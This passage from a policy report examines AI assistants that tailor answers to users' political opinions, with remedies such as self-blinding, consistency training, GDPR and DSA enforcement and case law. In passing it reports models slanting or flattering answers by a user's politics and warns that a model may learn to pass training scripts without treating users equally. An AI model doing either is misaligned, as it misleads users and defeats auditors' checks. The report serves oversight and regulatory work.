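In these comparisons, the researchers removed the details themselves. When the models had to do it, they often didn't. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 queried a copy of itself in only 24 percent of cases, and a third of its messages to the copy still contained "he" or "she". A company would do better to have its software automatically send every political question to a fresh copy of the model.

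Politics would be harder to remove than gender, because clues to it can appear throughout a conversation. If the question itself contains "death tax", the software would have to reword it. Sending the copy only the question removes most of the clues, but it also leaves out facts such as the user's city or that they are a tenant, which may make the answer less useful. The copy may also answer as if a liberal researcher were asking. Each extra call costs money and makes the user wait longer.

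One clear advantage of self-blinding for regulation is that it leaves a record of what the copy received, what it answered and what the user finally got. An inspector could compare the two answers, and a company could show the user the copy's answer as the one a stranger would have received.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training would try to change the model itself. The developer asks the model a neutral question with no information about the user and saves the answer. The developer then puts different political histories before the same question and trains the model to give the saved answer every time. Users wouldn't have to wait longer for answers, and the method could work on clues that no filter recognises.

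There is indirect evidence that training could help. Törnberg and colleagues made one small model much more responsive to party labels by training it on partisan feedback, so the opposite kind of training might make a model less responsive.

Developers would need to train on opinions as well as labels, since Fu and colleagues found that a model that readily follows one doesn't necessarily follow the other. They would also need examples in which the answer *should* change, such as a request for the conservative reading or a false claim that needs correcting. Otherwise the model might learn to ignore whatever users say. If the saved answers lean to one side, everyone will get that slant. A model may also learn to pass the scripts used in training without treating other conversations equally, so the auditor should keep some scripts secret.

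### When testing needs real people's politics

A paired-user test uses invented users, so it doesn't need anybody's real political opinions, but invented users may not talk like real ones. To find out whether an assistant treats its actual conservative and progressive users differently, a company has to know or infer those users' political opinions. It then needs an exception under GDPR Article 9, even if its only aim is to make the answers fairer.

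The European Union's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation.

The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Political conditioning fits best under fundamental rights, because the Charter names political opinion but no EU directive bans political discrimination in services. A company must also show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be effective. Scripted users are a kind of synthetic data, so the company would have to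 explain what it can't learn from them, such as how months of real chat history affect an answer. The company must restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection bodies wanted the exception to apply only where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". Article 4a lists kinds of harm instead of using that phrase. It also doesn't require companies outside the high-risk category to look for bias.

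Companies may also be able to recruit volunteers who state their politics and explicitly agree to the use of their chats, much as Jain and colleagues worked with 38 students. In *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (Hitchcock, 2026), the lawyer Tim Hickman says that none of the other Article 9 exceptions is viable for testing AI systems, but that seems too sweeping when participants have explicitly agreed. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, but they would be a useful check on the scripts.

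Consent would also help outside researchers, because a company that relies on Article 4a is not allowed to give other parties access to the sensitive data. The company could study its real users' politics itself, but an independent auditor would have to work with scripted users or volunteers instead of the labelled conversations.

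## Enforcement options compared

An audit can show that an assistant gives conservatives and progressives different answers, but someone with legal power has to act on the result. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on such a case. The closest cases concern political adverts, guesses about party preferences, voting advice and the launch of ChatGPT.

### The record so far

In 2023 the European Commission promoted posts on X to win Dutch support for its proposed law on child abuse material online, which critics call "chat control" because it could let authorities read private messages. The targeting excluded users interested in terms such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen" and "Giorgia Meloni". noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Thirteen months later, in December 2024, the Supervisor found the targeting illegal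 and reprimanded the Commission, according to noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*. It imposed no fine because the Commission had already stopped.

noyb points out that some of the terms weren't directly political but still stood in for political views. An assistant could use "death tax" in the same way. But an advertiser chooses its keywords deliberately and leaves a record of them, whereas a model may react to a phrase that nobody chose.

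The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable library of their adverts. In July 2025 nine organisations also complained, using evidence that the research group AI Forensics had found in X's library, that X had let advertisers target people by their politics. Their joint statement, CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025), alleges that the fashion company Shein targeted users who had engaged with keywords about French politics, and that TotalEnergies excluded users who had engaged with keywords about green politicians. The organisations filed the complaint with the Commission and the French media regulator, according to BusinessWorld's *X hit by complaints to EU over user data and targeted advertising*. No such library exists for assistants' answers, so anyone who wants similar evidence has to create it with scripted users.

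Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok the policy preferences of 1,500 invented voters and asked which three parties suited each voter best (Al Jazeera, *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025). *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent with one chatbot. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs exactly.

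DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) describes how chatbots matched almost any right-wing preference to the PVV and almost any left-wing one to GroenLinks-PvdA. Voters had asked for tailored advice, but the chatbots seem to have reduced their detailed views to left or right, much as an assistant might assume that every conservative opposes rent control. Giving everyone the same answer would not fix this, since voters with different views need different advice. About a week before the election, the watchdog warned voters and asked the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. This response was fast, but neither the warning nor the request was binding.

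Austria has the best precedent on inferred opinions. Its postal company, Österreichische Post, calculated the likelihood that each of about 2.2 million people would be interested in particular parties' election adverts, and sold some of the results. In 2019 the data protection authority fined it €18 million. One court ended the case, a higher court revived it, and the fine was reduced to €16 million and then, in June 2026, to €13 million, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*. The highest administrative court confirmed that these guesses were special category data.

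The postal company's privacy staff had wrongly concluded that the guesses weren't personal data, so they never considered Article 9. In *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof still found gross negligence but counted the internal review in the company's favour when setting the fine. An AI company that dismisses its model's guesses as mere probabilities would take a similar risk. According to BDK Advokati's *Austria*, an Austrian court also held that such a guess affects people if it leads to different treatment. In that case, some people received a party's marketing and others didn't. An assistant that argues against rent control because it takes the user for a conservative also treats people differently. However, the postal company had stored its guesses, which an assistant might not do.

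Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT. Its findings concerned the legal basis for training, privacy information, an unreported data breach and age checks, not politics. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, without rejecting those findings. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish office in February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it decided. The judge held that the case should have moved to Dublin, and didn't rule on OpenAI's other nine objections.

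*Establish, Then Escape?* criticises this reasoning because Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there, so perhaps nobody can now punish it. That gap wouldn't protect OpenAI if ChatGPT misused political opinions today, but it could help a company with no EU office. About a dozen authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, which might escape their fines by opening an EU office just before the first is issued.

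Regulators have achieved more by applying pressure. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) notes that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked a court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on EU users' public posts, and by September X had agreed to stop. The Commission's more recent inquiry into Grok, announced in February 2026, concerns sexualised images (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

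### Consumer law

A user can complain that a company misled its customers without showing that any data were sensitive. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a false claim or an important omission is unlawful if it is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that this includes entering a shop, and the Commission's 2021 guidance extends it to continuing to use an online service. Making up one's mind about rent control doesn't count, but a consumer organisation could argue that people keep using an assistant because they wrongly believe it gives everyone the same answer.

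In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A slanted account of rent control probably wouldn't meet that test, since it costs the user no money and other accounts are easy to find. Deception requires only a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone.

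The FTC could test claims such as Microsoft's statement that Copilot is designed not to personalise on political affiliation. If audits showed that Copilot's answers varied with users' politics anyway, the FTC could ask whether the statement was deceptive. Microsoft could respond that it had described a design and hadn't guaranteed a result. An American court would probably have fewer free speech objections to such a case than to a rule about the answers themselves, because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading claims about a product.

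The FTC has used this power in a political profiling case. In 2019 it found that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had deceived Facebook users by telling them its personality app wouldn't collect identifying information. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data the app had collected, but by then Cambridge Analytica had been bankrupt for more than a year.

Enforcement that relies on broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that says nothing about political opinions is harder to sue than one that publishes a clear commitment and breaks it. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every company to say whether it uses users' political opinions to tailor answers, which would give consumer authorities a statement to check. Politics could also influence enforcement in the United States, because presidents appoint the FTC's leaders and users can't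 sue under Section 5 themselves.

### Eight ways to enforce a restriction

All but the last of these options have some basis in existing law. The delays are rough estimates from the few cases there are.

| Option | Who can start it | What they must prove | Remedy | Likely delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection order or fine | A user, an organisation acting for users, or the authority | Use of political opinions without a valid exception | Order to stop or delete data; fine | Weeks for an urgent order; up to seven years for a final fine | Consent can make one-sided answers lawful |
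| Collective damages | An approved consumer or privacy organisation | A breach, actual harm and a link between them | Money | Several years | Harm is hard to show |
| Equality claim | The user; in some places an equality body | Worse treatment because of political opinion | Damages; sometimes an order | Over four years in *Ashers* | Many countries don't cover politics in services |
| Advertising regulator | Anyone by complaint, or the regulator | The answer is a political advert that breaks the rules | Order; fine | Perhaps years; the rules are new | Most ordinary answers aren't adverts |
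| DSA risk audit | The Commission; auditors check every year | Poor risk assessment or inadequate measures | Changes to the service; fine | A year for an audit; two or more for a fine | Covers few services and doesn't define fairness |
| Consumer law | Consumer authorities and organisations in the EU; the FTC | A misleading claim or omission, or an unfair practice | Order; sometimes penalties | Months to years | Weak if the company promises nothing |
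| Purchasing terms | The government buyer | Breach of contract | Suspension or termination | Days to months | Covers only what the government buys |
| Disclosure with an off switch | A regulator, or user groups if the law lets them sue | The notice or switch is missing, hidden or ineffective | Order to redesign, with penalties | About four months in a similar Dutch case | People may not use it, and it may miss unstored guesses |

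Collective damages could be large because assistants have so many users, but people who liked the answers they got would find it difficult to show the harm that the GDPR requires. In an early claim over Österreichische Post's guesses about people's party preferences, the regional court in Feldkirch awarded one person €800, according to datenrecht.ch. Paying that to all 2.2 million people would have cost €1.76 billion, about 135 times the final fine, but an appeal court overturned the award. In 2023, in another claim over the same guesses (C-300/21), the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. People must show that they suffered harm, although it needn't be serious.

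The strongest options are the data protection order, the risk audit and the off switch, because none requires a user to prove that an answer was unfair.

### Data protection orders

A data protection authority can demand access to a company's records and systems. It can find a stored note such as "opposes housing regulation", ask for proof of consent, and order the company to stop using the note or delete it. It can do this without comparing the AI system's answers or deciding which was better.

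An order is more useful than a fine for changing how an AI system answers. A fine may deter other companies, but it doesn't itself change the system, and a company with good lawyers can dispute the amount for years. A company can also appeal against an order, but Italy's intervention on ChatGPT and Ireland's on Grok changed the companies' behavior within weeks or months.

Ordinary complaints take much longer. Four German parties broke the GDPR with their Facebook adverts during the 2021 election campaign. noyb complained in 2023, and Berlin's authority issued its decisions in 2026, after Germany had held another federal election. If a complaint about an AI assistant took that long, it would be decided well after the election that prompted it.

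Article 9 doesn't require balanced answers, so an order would work well for enforcing a ban on tailoring answers without the user's request, but poorly for enforcing a rule about facts.

### Risk audits under the DSA

When the DSA's extra duties start to apply to ChatGPT in January 2027, OpenAI must assess its risks and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. These duties apply even if no user complains. The Commission can demand internal data and explanations of how the system works, so it could find out whether OpenAI had measured how stored political opinions affect answers.

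The DSA allows the Commission to issue guidelines, as it did on election risks in 2024. The Commission could make these audits more useful by issuing guidelines that recommend paired-user tests. OpenAI would then have to run the tests or explain what it did instead, and the Commission could compare results from year to year. Without such guidelines, a company may test as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do now, by varying the question but not the user.

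However, the company writes the first assessment and chooses the auditor. Only the Commission can enforce these duties against the largest services, and it is slow. It opened its first DSA proceedings, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. Fabbri (2026) notes in *Ineffective by design* that the Commission has been cautious under pressure from the Trump administration, but doubts that this fully explains why it has published so little guidance on recommender systems.

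The audit is therefore better at detecting a pattern than at stopping one quickly.

### An off switch that stays off

The DSA already makes the largest platforms offer feeds that don't rely on profiling. A Dutch case shows how such a duty can work. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed, but the option was hard to find and turned off whenever the user reopened the app. In April 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to Ireland's media regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In September, with a Dutch election weeks away, Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam under an urgent procedure.

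On 2 October, the court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep it on when Dutch users moved between sections or reopened the apps. Fabbri reports that the judges thought making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue". Meta had said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them by 6 January 2026, although about 4 percent of users were still waiting in mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

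Bits of Freedom only had to show that the feed setting didn't last, not that the profiled feed had misled any voters. Anyone can check whether a setting lasts by closing an app and opening it again. A law on assistants could use the same test. If a user turns off the use of political opinions, the setting should stay off in new chats and after updates.

An option to delete users' political opinions from an assistant's memory should also leave the rest of the memory working. Bits of Freedom complained that users who chose the unprofiled feed lost important functions. Users of an assistant would face a similar penalty if they could delete their politics only by deleting their city and job as well.

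Checking that the switch works is harder, because deleting a user's political label doesn't remove other clues to their views. An auditor would have to run paired-user tests with the switch on and off. If the gap between the answers given to conservatives and progressives stayed the same, the switch would be largely ineffective.

Fabbri also asks whether people will use such controls, and the Commission has sought outside experts to study how often they do. If few people change the setting, the default will apply to almost everyone. Conditioning answers on political opinions should then be off by default, which would make this option close to a ban unless the user asks for it.

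### The remembered and inferred cases

An AI system may save a note from a user's old letter to a newspaper about keeping the government out of the housing market. If the user finds that note in their memory settings or in a copy of their data, they have most of the evidence for a data protection complaint. An off switch should also work well, because the software can identify the note and exclude it when answering.

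The other options help this user less. For an equality claim in Belfast, the user would have to show that the answer was worse, and the advertising rules probably wouldn't apply. A consumer law claim would depend on what the company said. If it had promised not to store political opinions without permission, the note would be good evidence that it had broken that promise.

The user who mentioned a hunting licence and the "death tax" has a much weaker case. They can complain to a data protection authority, but it is unsettled whether Article 9 covers a guess that nobody stores. The Austrian ruling would help a lot if the software had stored a conservatism score, but only a little if the model had only reacted to a phrase. An off switch might have no effect, and an equality claim would probably fail for lack of evidence.

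A risk audit suits this case best. The auditor can run the same conversation hundreds of times with and without the clues, then measure the difference without having to prove that the model made a guess. But an audit can at most lead to a change in the service as a whole. The user wouldn't get compensation, and might never learn that their answer had been slanted.

A government buyer could write a contract that requires paired-user tests, both with stored political opinions and with indirect clues to them. It could then suspend a model that failed. That would protect officials who use the assistant at work, but it would protect other users only if the company sold everyone the same version.

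### Common obstacles

Users see only their own answers, which weakens all of these options. Regulators and independent organisations can compare answers across users, but companies' terms often forbid fake accounts or automated use of their consumer apps. A law could let approved testers create scripted accounts with memory turned on. Without such a law, researchers may have to test the programming interface (API) instead of the app. The company also shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers, or it could treat them more carefully than everyone else's.

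Models also change faster than courts resolve cases. Grok's answers on abortion changed within five months in Timoneda's tests, while the Austrian case lasted nearly seven years. By the end of a case that long, the parties could be arguing about a model that nobody had used for six years. A regulator could require companies to keep retired versions, with their system prompts, so that auditors can still run them. That would be better for privacy than keeping all users' old chats as evidence. Orders should also describe the forbidden conduct, such as using political opinions without consent, so that they still apply after the next release.

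With open-weight models, which anyone can download, one company may train the model, another may host it, and a third may build the app and its memory. The trainer may have caused the model's tendency to agree with users without ever receiving their data, which the app's developer holds. Data protection law deals with this fairly well when a business runs the app, because that business is normally the data controller and can delete its notes about users. But it can't easily retrain the model, so it might be unable to comply with an order to remove a slant that comes from training. A rule could instead let the business choose another model or send political questions to a copy that receives no information about the user.

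Someone who runs a model at home for their own use is outside the GDPR. There is also less reason to intervene, because that person controls the model's memory and instructions, even if the model still flatters them. A political party that downloads a model for its campaign chatbot is covered as a data controller, and regulators can easily find it.

In cross-border cases, the user's own authority often can't decide the complaint. OpenAI, Meta and X have their European offices in Ireland, so a complaint from Rome or Amsterdam usually ends up in Dublin. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a complaint against OpenAI that began at the Dutch authority and ended in May 2025 with an agreement and the withdrawal of the complaint. That may have satisfied the complainant, but it gave other users no ruling to rely on.

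In urgent cases, Article 66 of the GDPR lets an authority outside the lead country impose measures in its own territory for up to three months. That would cover most election campaigns, if the authority could show that it couldn't wait for the Irish regulator to act. National courts offer another route, as the case against Meta showed. Meta objected that such questions belong to the Commission and other European regulators, not national courts. For now, the Amsterdam order protects only users in the Netherlands, and a win for Meta at the Dutch Supreme Court could undo it.
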